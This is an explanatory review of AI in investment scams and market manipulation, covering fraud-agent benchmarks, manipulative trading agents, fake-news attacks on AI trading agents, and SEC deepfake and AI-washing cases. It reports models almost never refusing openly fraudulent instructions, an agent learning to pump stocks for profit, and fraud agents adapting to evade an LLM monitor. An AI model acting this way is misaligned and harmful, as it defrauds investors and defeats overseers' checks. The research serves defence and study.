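The models almost never refused to take part, even though their instructions were openly fraudulent. Llama 3.1 405B was the exception and often chose to do nothing. Among the others, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, at 0.3%. Ren and colleagues suggest that safety training focuses on single questions and answers and does not carry over well to agents that act over many steps.

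### Why 41% is not a forecast for people

The users in these experiments were also language models, and the results depend heavily on which model played them. The same DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters defrauded 11% of users played by Qwen-2.5-32B, 4% of those played by the larger Qwen-2.5-72B, and 1% of those played by DeepSeek-V3.

A simulated user has no savings to lose, no spouse who might object and no real memory of an earlier scam. It also may not feel the loneliness or the fear of missing out that scammers exploit in people. The experiment is good evidence that AI agents can divide the work of a fraud and carry it out, but only tests on people can show how persuasive the agents are.

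The network also had an unusually high share of fraudsters. When Ren and colleagues kept 10 fraud agents but raised the number of users from 100 to 500, DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 7 users (1.4%) instead of 12. A larger network did not protect users if the number of fraud agents grew with it. With 100 fraud agents and 1,000 users, the fraud spread more slowly at first but ended at 16.5%, close to the 18% in a matching small network.

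### The countermeasures

Ren and colleagues tried three defences. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 were:

| Defence | Users defrauded | Private conversations ending in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 45.8% |
| Warning labels | 10% | 50.0% |
| Banning suspicious accounts | 3% | 6.7% |
| All users share warnings | 2% | 12.5% |

Warning labels on posts and in private chats were the weakest defence. Ren and colleagues read the higher success rate in private conversations as a sign that the fraud agents adapted to the warnings, but the difference could easily be chance. Eleven successes in 24 conversations would give a rate of 45.8%, and a twelfth would raise it to 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning, the labels lowered both rates slightly.

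Banning accounts worked much better. A language model monitor read each account's public activity, gave the account a risk score and banned the accounts with high scores. It caught about three-quarters of the DeepSeek-V3 fraud agents and banned no innocent users. In a separate test, the remaining fraud agents could change their behaviour after each round of bans, and the average share the monitor caught fell from about 90% to about 75%. The lack of false bans is encouraging, but an error rate too small to show up among 100 users could still affect many thousands of people on a large platform.

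In the last defence, users who spotted or fell for a scam warned others publicly and privately. This worked nearly as well when only half the users took part. Real communities may struggle to match this because many victims of investment scams never tell anyone.

### A pump that nobody planned

The fraud agents in that benchmark had orders to defraud. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) looked at whether a trading agent could come to manipulate a market when its only goal was profit.

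The agent traded in a simulation that replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and a fund over five days. About every 30 seconds, it chose how many shares to buy or sell. It also chose a number between −1 and 1, which set the tone of a social media post that a language model then wrote. Its reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value. It was not instructed to mislead anyone, and it was not told what the number did.

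A second trader read a sample of posts about once a minute, used software to label each one positive, neutral or negative, and traded in the direction of the prevailing mood. The learning agent could therefore pump a stock by accident. While trying out actions at random, it might write a very positive post when it happened to hold shares. The second trader would buy, the price would rise, and the agent's portfolio would gain value. Training would then make the agent more likely to choose a positive tone the next time it held shares. It could learn in the same way to talk a stock down when it had bet on a fall.

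Byrd compared this with a version in which both traders were active but the agent could not post. The agent's average daily profit was 50% higher when it could post, at about $803 compared with $533. Its profits rose for seven of the nine securities, and the second trader's average loss grew by 14%.

That 14% is only about $2.45 a day, while the learning agent gained an extra $270. Most of the gain must therefore have come from somewhere else, probably trading against the replayed orders, which could not react as live traders would. Results also varied by thousands of dollars from one trial to the next. The experiment is good evidence that manipulation can arise from a profit goal alone, but the 50% is a rough figure for one artificial market.

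Other simulations have had similar results. *Multi-Agent Market Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning with High-Frequency Historical Order Streams* (Byrd, 2025) describes earlier work in which a simpler learning trader discovered spoofing, the practice of placing orders and cancelling them to give a false impression of demand. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, reports that learning algorithms in a simulated market find ways to collude and manipulate prices.

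A company whose AI agent can both post and trade could end up running a pump that none of its staff had planned. Fraud laws that require scienter (intent or, in most US courts, recklessness) are harder to apply in such a case. The risk comes from combining the two abilities, since the agent needs both a position to profit from and a way to talk it up.

### When the investor's software is the audience

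A tout may not need to persuade a person if the investor lets software make the trading decisions. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that the broker Robinhood now lets customers connect outside AI agents that trade for them, and that Interactive Brokers and Public.com have since done the same.

Wang and Saxena built a simple trading agent on GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive model, and tested it on 15 US stocks. Adding fabricated news or market information to the agent's usual data changed its decision 62% of the time on average. Text meant to override its instructions succeeded only 14% of the time. The fabricated information probably worked more often because a trading agent is supposed to act on news, and a false report looks like news.

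False good news worked better than false bad news in every matched pair the study tested. The agent usually held no shares, so it could buy on good news but often had nothing to sell on bad news. That suits a tout, who needs buyers. Larger models resisted some kinds of false information but still acted on most invented factual claims.

How a system combines several agents also matters. In Wang and Saxena's tests, a hierarchical team cut the success rate to 9%, while agents that debated as equals still changed their decision 74% of the time. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted negative social media posts about Apple in a one-month trading simulation. A single agent's return fell by 5 to 6 percentage points. The return of a team that also had analysts for news and company accounts fell by 0.6 to 4.4 points, depending on how many of the posts it read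 were fake. The simulation covered only one stock and one month, and it tested negative posts, whereas a tout would use positive ones.

A trading agent can also be manipulated even when its returns stay stable. *TradeTrap* (2025) found that coordinated fake news reduced the returns of an agent that adapted freely to new information. An agent that followed a more fixed procedure held up better because its rigid structure limited the damage, but the fake news still influenced its decisions.

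All three studies put the false material directly into what the agents read. A real tout would have to get it there first, which again depends on reach and on how carefully the software selects its sources. If a false post gets through, it could reach many similar agents at once and prompt them all to buy, without the tout talking to anyone privately.

An AI trading agent may also buy a pumped stock just because its price is rising, without having read any false news. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) found that language-model traders in a simulated auction tended to expect recent price movements to continue.

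## What have real cases shown about the use of AI?

In known fraud cases, scammers have used AI to disguise themselves in deepfake advertisements and have attracted investors by claiming that AI picks winning trades. They may also use AI to write the messages that win a victim's trust. Deepfakes and AI branding appear in many court filings, but evidence that AI wrote these messages is scarce.

Most of the claims below are accusations. An indictment or a civil complaint sets out what the government intends to prove. A court enters a default judgment when the defendant never answers, so it rules without hearing the other side. Defendants who settle often accept a penalty without admitting wrongdoing.

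### From a deepfake advertisement to a withdrawal fee

In December 2025, the SEC sued three supposed crypto trading platforms, including Morocoin, and four "investment clubs" that sent them customers. According to the SEC's *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2025), the seven companies took at least $14 million from US retail investors between January 2024 and January 2025. The case appears to be still open, so these claims remain allegations.

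The clubs recruited through social media advertisements, some with deepfake videos of prominent financial professionals. People who responded joined WhatsApp groups, where each club had a "professor" who commented on the economy and an "assistant" who dealt with members day to day. Both sent out trade recommendations that they said came from AI-generated "signals". Some members posted screenshots of winning trades and praised the signals. The SEC believes that people working for the scheme posted at least some of these.

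The professors and assistants then told members to open accounts on the platforms. The platforms and clubs reassured them by citing government licences that the platforms did not hold and business registrations, which are little evidence that a company is honest. Investors paid in crypto, by bank transfer, or in cash that a courier collected. The websites showed live prices and account balances, but no trading took place.

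Most of the losses came later, when the clubs began promoting "security token offerings", which they compared to initial public offerings. The tokens belonged to invented companies supposedly working on brain-computer interfaces, satellites and humanoid robots. The professor at one club, AI Wealth, promised "a 0 risk advantage and 100% explosive profits" from one token, and said an AI program had valued the company behind another at $20 billion. One investor gave a courier $50,000 in cash, bought the first of these tokens and believed he had made about $300,000.

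The platforms also offered fake loans, adding "borrowed" money to customers' balances when nobody had lent anything. One woman paid $115,900 of her own money, "borrowed" another $800,000, and thought she had made more than $25 million. Customers who tried to withdraw had to repay these loans first, with money from outside the platform. The platforms also announced that the SEC was investigating them and would freeze all accounts for about three years. They then offered faster withdrawals for a fee, but customers who paid it still got nothing.

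The SEC has traced these losses so far:

| Investment club | Platform | Fake tokens promoted | Traced losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Wealth | Morocoin | NNET, SCT | $6.58 million |
| Lane Wealth | Morocoin | NNET, SCT | $3.06 million |
| Zenith Asset Tech Foundation | Cirkor | HMB | $3.72 million |
| AI Investment Education Foundation | Berge | HMB | $0.68 million |

The SEC identified 57 investors who lost crypto and 26 who lost ordinary currency. Some people may be in both groups, so the average loss per investor was between about $169,000 and $246,000.

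The deepfakes helped bring people into the chat groups, but most of the money came in after members had spent time talking with the professors and assistants. The supposed AI signals gave those conversations some authority. The SEC alleges that the signal software did not exist. The Record's *SEC sues crypto firms for defrauding investors out of $14 million* instead reported that the companies had filled the chats with AI-generated tips. It also reported that "many" of the advertisements used deepfakes, where the SEC had alleged "some".

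### Ostin Technology and its deepfakes

Ostin Technology makes display screens, operates mainly in China, and listed its shares on Nasdaq. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Co-CEO of Chinese publicly traded technology company and financial advisor indicted* describes charges from September 2025 against its co-chief executive, Lai Kui Sen, and a financial adviser, Yan Zhao. Prosecutors allege that the two men arranged for fifteen co-conspirators to receive tens of millions of shares, and that the group paid the company nothing for more than 70 million of them.

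A campaign to raise the share price began on 15 April 2025, the day the group received its first shares. The group made more than $110 million in profit by selling shares, according to the indictment. On 26 June the share price fell by over 94%, which cut the company's market value by more than $950 million.

The $950 million is the fall in the company's market value, which is more than investors lost of their own money. Market value is the share price multiplied by all the shares, including those that insiders received for almost nothing. Shareholders who are suing the company say that insiders received roughly 80 million shares, about 75% of the total, which implies about 107 million shares in all. On their figures, the insiders' shares cost about six cents each, or $4.8 million in total. The price fell from $9.40 to $0.55, which would cut the value of 107 million shares by about $944 million,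 close to the prosecutors' figure. But only some of those shares had changed hands at anything like $9.40, so the $110 million is a better guide to what outside buyers lost as a group.

In its announcement, the Justice Department said the promoters impersonated real investment advisers and touted the stock on social media, but it did not mention deepfakes or AI. The detailed deepfake claims come from seven shareholders from six countries who sued in February 2026. InvestmentNews' *Legal* (2026) reports their allegation that sponsored advertisements on Facebook and Instagram used deepfakes of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the Goldman Sachs strategist David Kostin.

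The shareholders also say that promoters used simpler disguises, building fake profiles from the names, photographs and credentials of registered advisers and naming one WhatsApp group after the television commentator Karen Finerman. In the groups, people posing as fellow investors gave daily instructions to buy and promised returns of 15% to 25% a week. The organisers removed anyone who objected and told many members to hold their shares until 4 July, eight days after the crash. No court had ruled on these claims when the suit was reported.

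Caixin's *A U.S.-Listed Chinese Microcap Sat at the Center of a $110 Million* (2026) attributes its account of a scheme driven by deepfakes to US prosecutors. Its list of people impersonated also differs, adding the investors Bill Ackman and Kevin O'Leary and the market commentator Tom Lee to Musk. Prosecutors may have added the deepfakes in a later filing, or Caixin may have combined their account with others. The deepfake claims are plausible, because victims saw the advertisements and could have saved copies, but the shareholders are the only clear source for them. Even if the claims are true, nobody has shown how many people bought shares because of a deepfake rather than a copied photograph.

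### AI as the product

Scammers advertise their supposed AI, so investigators can easily document the claim. In September 2026 the SEC sued two platforms, Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro, that had promised AI-powered trading. TSAI Pro offered to rent customers AI bots that would trade for them. According to Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026), the SEC alleges that customers lost more than $15 million and that neither platform did any trading. The SEC called the two schemes high-tech versions of old-fashioned scams.

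Cryptoaiml accounted for about $12.5 million of the losses, which came from more than 300 investors. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes the SEC's allegations that the promoters claimed a "98% accuracy rate" for their AI signals and said the team would compensate investors for any loss. The promoters also allegedly posed as the president of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, in a WhatsApp group called "Citadel AI Community". They allegedly copied biographical details from the firm's website to do this, and Romero mentions no deepfake.

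The promoters also exploited the SEC's filing system. Within 14 days of incorporating, they filed a Form D, a notice that a company is selling securities under an exemption from registration. It named an executive, James Peat, who does not appear to exist. Cryptoaiml's website presented the notice as SEC certification, although anyone can file one and filing does not mean that the SEC has approved the company. No court has tested these allegations.

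Some AI-branded schemes do not depend on a fake platform. *SEC Says AI Crypto Trading Bot Was $12M Ponzi Scheme* (Corso, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the SEC accused a Texas man of keeping millions of dollars he had promised to trade with an AI bot. A Ponzi scheme pays earlier investors with money from later ones, so it can deliver "returns" for a while without a bot.

Established firms have made false claims about AI too. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had said that it used AI to analyse its clients' data for investment decisions, but the SEC found that it did not. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. Unlike Cryptoaiml, which provided no real service, both were real advisory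 firms that had exaggerated their technology, a practice often called AI washing.

Claiming to use AI helps a scammer explain why an ordinary person could suddenly earn extraordinary returns, and gives the scammer an excuse for not saying how. It is harder to say whether the claim brings in more money, because the cases have no comparison group and some very large schemes seem to have succeeded without it.

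### Large schemes with no visible AI

The biggest of the SEC's recent fake-platform cases has no reported connection with AI. In November 2026 the SEC sued eight Colorado companies that it says stole more than $37 million, more than the alleged losses from Morocoin, Cryptoaiml, TSAI Pro and their associates combined. Romero (2026) reports in *SEC sues eight fake advisor firms over $37m rotating crypto scheme* that there were more than 1,500 investors, which makes the average alleged loss roughly $25,000.

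According to EconoTimes' *SEC charges eight entities over alleged $37 million crypto fraud* (2026), the operators ran four fake advisers, each paired with a fake crypto platform, and replaced each pair with the next after a few months. Social media advertisements led investors into group and private chats, where the adviser began with tips on US stocks and later pushed the crypto platform. Sceptical investors received forged SEC certificates. EconoTimes mentions no deepfakes, AI signals or AI-written messages.

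Two stock cases from June 2026 also rest only on allegations, and the alleged methods were even cruder. *U.S. Attorney Announces Recovery Of $19.5 Million* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) describes civil claims to cash and stock from the promotion of CTRL Group and Dreamland, two Hong Kong companies listed on Nasdaq.

Social media accounts promoted CTRL Group with hundreds of identical comments, such as "$MCTR Here We Go", followed by a link to a chat group. On 3 June 2025 the shares opened at $7.12 and reached $33.69. By the end of the month they were at $2.82. Ten brokerage accounts opened by people in China or Hong Kong sold about 1.07 million shares for $12 million. Eight of the ten shared an internet address or device with at least one other. Language models are good at varying the wording of a message, so the identical comments suggest the promoters either weren't using one or didn't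 bother to vary the text.

The Dreamland scheme may have relied partly on share orders that the account holders had not authorised. In May 2026 the shares rose more than tenfold as social media posts promoted them as a "short squeeze", in which traders who had bet on a fall must buy shares back, which pushes the price up. Around the same time, someone used a financial adviser's stolen login to enter three clients' accounts and order about $22.9 million of the stock. The broker appears to have cancelled all the purchases. Meanwhile, a fund that had bought its shares directly from Dreamland sold $17.7 million worth.

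Several of the other cases involved false paperwork. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Hong Kong Businessman Indicted for Role in Filing False SEC Investment Adviser* describes charges from November 2025 against Guanhua Su, who allegedly helped create at least ten shell companies and register them with the SEC as investment advisers. Other members of the conspiracy allegedly used two of the shells to promote a Chinese company's stock on WhatsApp, promising returns of 300% to 500%. Foreign brokerage accounts sold as much as $211 million of the stock before the price fell by about 88% in one day.

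Another of the shells was the AI Investment Education Foundation, which the SEC later named as one of the Morocoin clubs. If the allegations are right, a single supplier provided fake advisers for both a ramp-and-dump and an investment confidence scam. The SEC has since challenged many more such filings. Its *False Forms ADV Filings* (2026), named after the form that investment advisers submit, lists at least eight suits from 27 August 2026 alone.

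The SEC has also won default judgments over false statements on a form. It obtained one against the AI Investment Education Foundation in April 2026 (SEC, 2026). *SEC Wins $1.18M Default Judgment Over Fabricated Form ADV Disclosures* (Nicholson, 2026) reports another in June against the similarly named AI Financial Education Foundation. The second company never appeared in court, and the judge ordered it to pay $1,182,254. Despite the companies' names, neither judgment establishes that anyone used AI.

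### Who wrote the messages?

The SEC does not allege in the Morocoin complaint that a language model wrote to victims, and the published accounts of the other cases contain no such claim. The FBI's July 2025 warning about bots in investment clubs comes closest, but it does not specify how many members are bots, and a person can run a fake account by hand.

The strongest claims of AI authorship come from security companies. In its 2026 "Truman Show" report, the security firm Check Point described an investment scam whose chat groups contained AI-generated experts and fellow investors. This is roughly what one would expect, given the cost of running fake members. But Check Point has a commercial interest in drawing attention to online threats because it sells protection against them. Also, an outside investigator who joins a chat group sees only the finished messages, which are weak evidence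 of whether AI wrote them.

It is hard to tell from the text of the Morocoin messages whether AI wrote them. The assistant at Lane Wealth warned that if members did not repay their loans, the club would "face a broken capital chain and go bankrupt". "Broken capital chain" is a literal translation of a common Chinese expression for running out of cash. A good language model asked to write in English would probably have chosen a more natural phrase, so this line looks more like a translation from Chinese. But either a person or a model could have written the Chinese original, and the other messages may have had a different origin.

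Prosecutors also have little reason to find out whether a person or a language model wrote a statement. To prove fraud, the SEC has to show that the statement was false and that the defendant is responsible for it. A promise of "0 risk" is false in either case, so proving who typed it would add work to the case without making it much stronger.

Evidence of what software scammers used would be hard to get. Victims can save a deepfake advertisement and remember a promoter's repeated promises of AI trading, but they can't see what software the "assistant" was using. The best evidence would be a seized computer, an AI company's records of a scammer's account, or testimony from someone who worked on the scheme. US lawyers rarely get any of these when the operators are overseas and never answer the complaint.

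Language models do not necessarily write most of the messages. Many of these scams operate from compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal groups hold trafficked workers and force them to chat with victims. These groups pay almost nothing for labour, so they save less by replacing it. A model could still translate, draft replies or let each worker handle more victims. It therefore seems very likely that models write some of the messages, but the court cases give no basis for estimating how many.

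### Selection and delay

Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimate in *Stock Price Manipulation* that authorities prosecute only about 0.3% of market manipulation, and the cases they pursue may not be typical. A case usually begins with victim complaints or suspicious trading data, and it continues only if investigators can trace the money or identify a defendant. The average traced loss in the Morocoin case was well above the $118,500 average in the FBI's investment fraud complaints, possibly because the SEC found larger payments easier to trace.

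Stock schemes are easier to detect without a victim's help than fake platforms, which leave no suspicious trades in market data. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, referred the Ostin case to prosecutors after its own market surveillance. Money from stock schemes can also be easier to recover, because operators of fake platforms tend to move deposits abroad quickly. Prosecutors seized $10.3 million from the CTRL Group accounts, about 86% of the sale proceeds, a year after the sales.

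The cases that become public can exaggerate some uses of AI and hide others. The SEC (2025) credits the Morocoin investigation to its Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit, which looks for fraud involving new technology. Because the unit and journalists are both interested in such cases, deepfakes and AI branding probably look more common than they are among frauds in general. AI-written text may be undercounted, since investigators can miss it even in a case they study closely.

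The cases also lag behind the technology. This table compares when each scheme ran with when the government publicly filed charges or claims:

| Case | Scheme ran | Public filing | Months from end to filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBit | October 2023 to June 2024 | September 2024 | 3 |
| Morocoin | January 2024 to January 2025 | December 2025 | 11 |
| Cryptoaiml | August 2024 to March 2025 | September 2026 | 18 |
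| Eight Colorado companies | August 2024 to May 2026 | November 2026 | 6 |
| Ostin Technology | April to June 2025 | September 2025 | 3 |
| CTRL Group | May to June 2025 | June 2026 | 12 |
| Dreamland | May 2026 | June 2026 | 1 |

Getting a judgment takes even longer. One of the SEC's first two cases over investment confidence scams, which it calls relationship investment scams, involved NanoBit, another alleged fake crypto platform. The operators allegedly impersonated financial professionals in WhatsApp groups. The SEC obtained a default judgment against four companies and two individuals in June 2026, about 32 months after the scheme began and 21 months after the agency sued (SEC, 2026).

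Five of the seven schemes had ended by the middle of 2025, and three of those began when the best language models were much less capable than today's. The lack of proven AI authorship in these cases is therefore weak evidence about what scammers are doing now. At the usual pace of enforcement, many of the frauds now using late-2026 models will not reach court until well into 2027 or later.

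## Does AI-written investment content affect trading?

Courts rarely establish whether AI wrote a promotion, but researchers can estimate this by using AI-text detectors on posts, then check how the market moved afterwards. On one speculative forum, AI-written posts tend to come before heavier and more erratic trading. It is much less clear that the posts cause this trading or that promoters write them.

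### What touts and influencers did without AI

The clearest evidence on paid articles predates language models. *Fake News* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2019) examines 171 articles in which paid authors knowingly gave investors false information about 47 companies. The researchers knew which articles were fake because a whistleblower had gone undercover to expose the scheme.

In the three days after publication, a fake article raised trading volume by over 50% more than a genuine one on the same site. Among the smallest companies, share prices rose by an average of 8% over six months, then fell over about a year to 2.5% below where they had started. The articles may not have caused the whole rise, because small companies often issued press releases at the same time.

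*Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2023) found that readers could not tell which articles were fake. Comments containing "fake" or "fraud" were no more common under the fake articles than under others. After the SEC's investigation became public, investors traded less on everything these sites published, including honest articles. For small companies, trading volume fell by 23.5%.

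Investors can also get bad tips from people who aren't touts. Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024), in *Finfluencers*, analysed 72 million messages from more than 29,000 people who post on StockTwits, a social network for investors. They used a statistical model to separate skill from luck:

| Type of influencer | Share | Monthly return from following their tips, relative to the return expected for the risk |
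|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 28% | up to +2.6% |
| Unskilled | 17% | about zero |
| "Antiskilled" | 55% | −2.3% |

The skilled influencers had fewer followers than the others and posted less often, so an AI-written tip doesn't have to be accurate to find an audience. Antiskilled influencers tended to recommend stocks that had already risen, and they were most active around price peaks. This can look like touting in the data, although many of them may have believed what they wrote.

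### How researchers identify AI text

*AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of AI-written investment posts. It compares Seeking Alpha with the Reddit forum r/WallStreetBets from December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to December 2024. Seeking Alpha pays authors for stock analysis, and its editors review each article before publication. Anyone can post instantly on WallStreetBets, and the posts are often about very risky trades. The sample has 57,581 Seeking Alpha articles and 64,848 WallStreetBets posts and comments.

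The researchers used GPTZero, a commercial detector that uses signals such as how predictable the wording is. It estimates the probability that a text was written by a person, by AI, or by a person with AI's help. They counted the last two as AI.

GPTZero was right 98% of the time in a test on 2,000 human-written texts from before ChatGPT and 17,124 AI-written ones, but labelling every text as AI would have scored 90%. A more informative study by Jabarian and Imas found that GPTZero wrongly flags at most 1% of medium and long human texts and misses at most 5% of AI texts.

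Even a 1% false-positive rate matters when AI text is rare. If 300 of 10,000 forum messages were AI-written, the detector would catch 285 of them and wrongly flag 97 of the 9,700 human ones, so about a quarter of the flagged messages would be human-written. The real rate may be lower, since GPTZero flagged almost nothing on either site before ChatGPT came out. But half of the WallStreetBets messages have fewer than 80 words, which gives the detector little text to analyze.

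By late 2023, AI text made up 13.7% of Seeking Alpha's articles. The site then banned it, and the share fell to about 3%. On WallStreetBets, the share rose more slowly, to about 7% by the end of 2024.

### Opposite results on the two sites

Hirshleifer and colleagues compared the five trading days after a stock had at least one AI-written post with other periods. They controlled for the number of posts, recent news, past returns and other differences between stocks. A "lottery-like" jump is a day when a stock's return is its best in 21 trading days and among the top tenth across all stocks. The bid-ask spread is the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell, so a narrower spread makes trading cheaper.

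| | Seeking Alpha | WallStreetBets |
|---|---|---|
| When AI use is higher | Author is new to the stock (22% above average) | After heavy buying by retail investors (44% to 55% above average) |
| Trading volume | No clear change | About 5% higher |
| Volatility | No clear change | About 10% higher (weak evidence) |
| Bid-ask spread | 5.3% narrower | No clear change |
| Odds of a lottery-like jump | 28.5% lower (weak evidence) | 44% higher |

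On Seeking Alpha, the tone of AI-written articles also predicted the next week's returns better than the tone of human-written ones. A given increase in an AI-written article's optimism predicted a return about 0.2 percentage points higher. The same increase in a human-written article preceded a slightly lower return, making the gap between the two 0.35 points.

On WallStreetBets, comments followed the tone of AI-written posts two to three times as closely as the tone of human-written posts. Hirshleifer and colleagues call this sentiment contagion. Comments on Seeking Alpha followed the tone of both AI-written and human-written articles at least that closely, so the AI posts on WallStreetBets may have produced only ordinary discussion. In a later version of the paper, Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2026) report that AI-assisted text was more analytical on Seeking Alpha and more emotional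 on WallStreetBets.

Some of the contrasts between the sites are weaker than they look. On days with an AI-written Seeking Alpha article, heavy net buying by retail investors predicted a rise in the stock's price better than usual, which suggests better-informed buying. The study found no significant effect of this kind on WallStreetBets. But in the analysis of both sites together, the WallStreetBets estimate was slightly larger (0.48 compared with 0.44 percentage points), though too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

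The 44% figure is also imprecise, because only about 1,240 of the 687,000 daily observations for WallStreetBets stocks had an AI-written post. The 95% confidence interval runs from an increase of about 1% to one of about 106%. Human-written posts preceded a 15% increase that was not statistically significant, and a rough calculation suggests that the gap between 15% and 44% could easily be due to chance.

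The July version of *Social Finance in the Age of AI* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI posts on WallStreetBets stimulated more discussion, but the December version found no such effect.

### Did the posts move the market?

AI use on WallStreetBets rises after retail investors have bought heavily, which makes it hard to tell whether AI-written posts affect trading. Suppose thousands of people buy a chip company's shares from Monday to Wednesday. On Thursday a shareholder asks ChatGPT to write a post about the company, and the share price swings sharply the following week. The earlier buying could have caused those swings even if nobody read the post.

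Hirshleifer and colleagues control for the stock's returns and volatility over the previous month, but their estimates for volume, volatility and jumps do not control for the surge in retail buying. They describe their results as associations. The posts could still have added to a rally that was already under way, and someone promoting the stock would have good reason to post then. Any such effect was probably modest, because the 5% rise in volume is far smaller than the 50% that Kogan and colleagues found for paid fake articles, though the two studies used different comparisons.

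Seeking Alpha's ban offers better causal evidence because it cut AI use abruptly. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Content Problem* summarises a study by Bradshaw, Ma, Yost and Zou of about 76,000 articles. Authors who adopted AI published 33.1% more articles than those who did not, and the ban sharply reversed this increase. In the ten minutes after publication, trading volume rose by 8.0% for AI-written articles and 15.6% for human-written ones. Investors seem to have found the AI articles less useful.

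This could be consistent with the finding that AI articles predicted returns better. If investors paid the articles little attention, any useful information in them would have taken longer to reach the price. Bradshaw and colleagues also found a benefit from the extra volume of writing. At the peak of AI use, the share of companies that Seeking Alpha's authors covered rose from about 40% to 47%, and stocks became 5% to 6% more liquid, meaning easier to trade without moving the price.

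### News that resembles AI-written fakes

Ng, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Market reactions to deceptive language in fake news*, compared human and AI deception more directly. They trained software to recognise the style of fake news, then scored articles about large US companies in the S&P 500 index on how closely they resembled human-written and AI-written fakes. Trading volume was lower and price moves were smaller than usual when articles resembled human-written fakes, while volume was higher and moves were larger when they resembled AI-written ones.

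Ng and colleagues see a risk that markets are poor at spotting AI-written deception. But the software scored writing style, and the articles were not known to be false. An accurate story drafted with AI could get a high score. Large price moves may also lead newsrooms to publish quickly, perhaps using AI, which would produce the same pattern without deception.

The result for human-style fakes is the opposite of what Kogan and colleagues found for articles they knew to be fake. Company size may explain some of the difference, since the paid articles promoted small companies and this study covers large ones in the S&P 500. Touting usually targets small stocks, so the study is a poor guide to it. Fake financial news was growing before ChatGPT, especially after 2016, according to research described in University of Colorado Boulder's *The rising threat of fake news in financial markets* (2025).

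### What happens when ChatGPT goes down

AI can also affect prices through the investors who consult it. If thousands of people ask the same chatbot about a stock and get similar answers, they may trade the same way. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) tested this using 21 ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. It compared trading in 2,340 stocks during each outage with trading at the same time of day over the previous five trading days.

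Retail trading volume fell by 5.6% during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that a fair number of investors were using ChatGPT to trade. Volatility fell by 9%, and stocks moved together less. A single common pattern explained 11.4% of the variation in returns across the market during outages, compared with 17% at other times. The researcher concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike, so their mistakes are more likely to add up.

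The outages were unexpected, so this is stronger evidence of cause than a comparison of posts. The herding claim is less certain. If ChatGPT made retail investors herd, their orders should have been less one-sided when it was down, but there was no significant change. The balance of buying and selling did become less steady. The study also measures disagreement only indirectly, through total trading volume, which includes professional traders. With only 21 outages, one or two unusual market days could affect the market-wide results.

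He also found signs of overreaction, with prices moving one way and then reversing, but only when retail investors were selling, whereas a stock promoter needs them to overreact by buying. The study has no data on what investors asked or what ChatGPT answered, and an outage would stop people from using ChatGPT to write posts as well as to get advice.

Other studies are more favourable to AI. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Cheng, Lin and Zhao also used ChatGPT outages and found that AI-assisted trading makes prices more informative in the long run. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), by Bertomeu and colleagues, reports that bid-ask spreads widened when Italy banned ChatGPT, whereas He found that they narrowed during outages. In *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ecker, Li and colleagues examined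 1.7 million stock-related questions to an AI platform in China and found that people asked more around company announcements, which looks more like research than following a crowd. AI probably helps many investors process real information, and there is suggestive evidence from He that it also synchronises their mistakes.

### Is it moderation, motive or the technology?

Because the same AI tools were available on both sites but the results differed, Hirshleifer and colleagues infer that AI's effect depends more on a site's rules, incentives and users than on the technology itself. An earlier study that didn't involve AI, *The Social Signal* (Cookson, Lu and colleagues, 2023), similarly traced differences in sentiment among three investor platforms to their users and design.

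Comparing human and AI posts within each site gives the inference some further support. On Seeking Alpha, lottery-like jumps were about 30% less likely after both human and AI articles, so the site, or the kind of stock its authors choose, seems to matter more than who wrote the article. On WallStreetBets, AI posts preceded higher volatility, and so did human posts unless the analysis controlled for the total number of posts.

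Crediting moderation in particular is much harder because the two sites differ in almost every way that could matter. Seeking Alpha's contributors must disclose their holdings and may not use several accounts, while WallStreetBets lets anonymous users have as many as they like. The average retail user of Seeking Alpha is 46 and reports a household income of $321,000. In a 2020 survey of WallStreetBets users, 72% were under 29 and nearly half earned less than $50,000. With only two sites, researchers cannot determine statistically which of these differences produced the results.

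Editorial review has also failed before, as when Seeking Alpha published some of the paid articles in Kogan and colleagues' study. When AI articles spread there, the site banned them instead of relying on its editors to pick out the good ones. A fair test would need a site to change its moderation while keeping the same users, or to apply different rules to randomly chosen groups.

### Why touting stays hidden in these data

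An AI-text detector can't show whether someone posted to manipulate other investors. Two WallStreetBets users who own shares in the same company might both ask ChatGPT for an enthusiastic post about it, one believing in the company and planning to hold for years, the other planning to sell as soon as readers start buying. Their posts could be identical, and the detector would then give them the same score. To tell the two users apart, a researcher would have to know what each held, whether anyone had paid them, and when they sold.

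AI-written text is a poor sign of bad intent because many honest investors use AI. In a survey of 2,175 retail investors, Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024) found that nearly half used generative AI, mainly to gather and interpret information. Account histories often reveal little about intent either. Two-thirds of the WallStreetBets authors in Hirshleifer and colleagues' sample appear only once, and a single post could come from a newcomer or from one of a stock promoter's many accounts.

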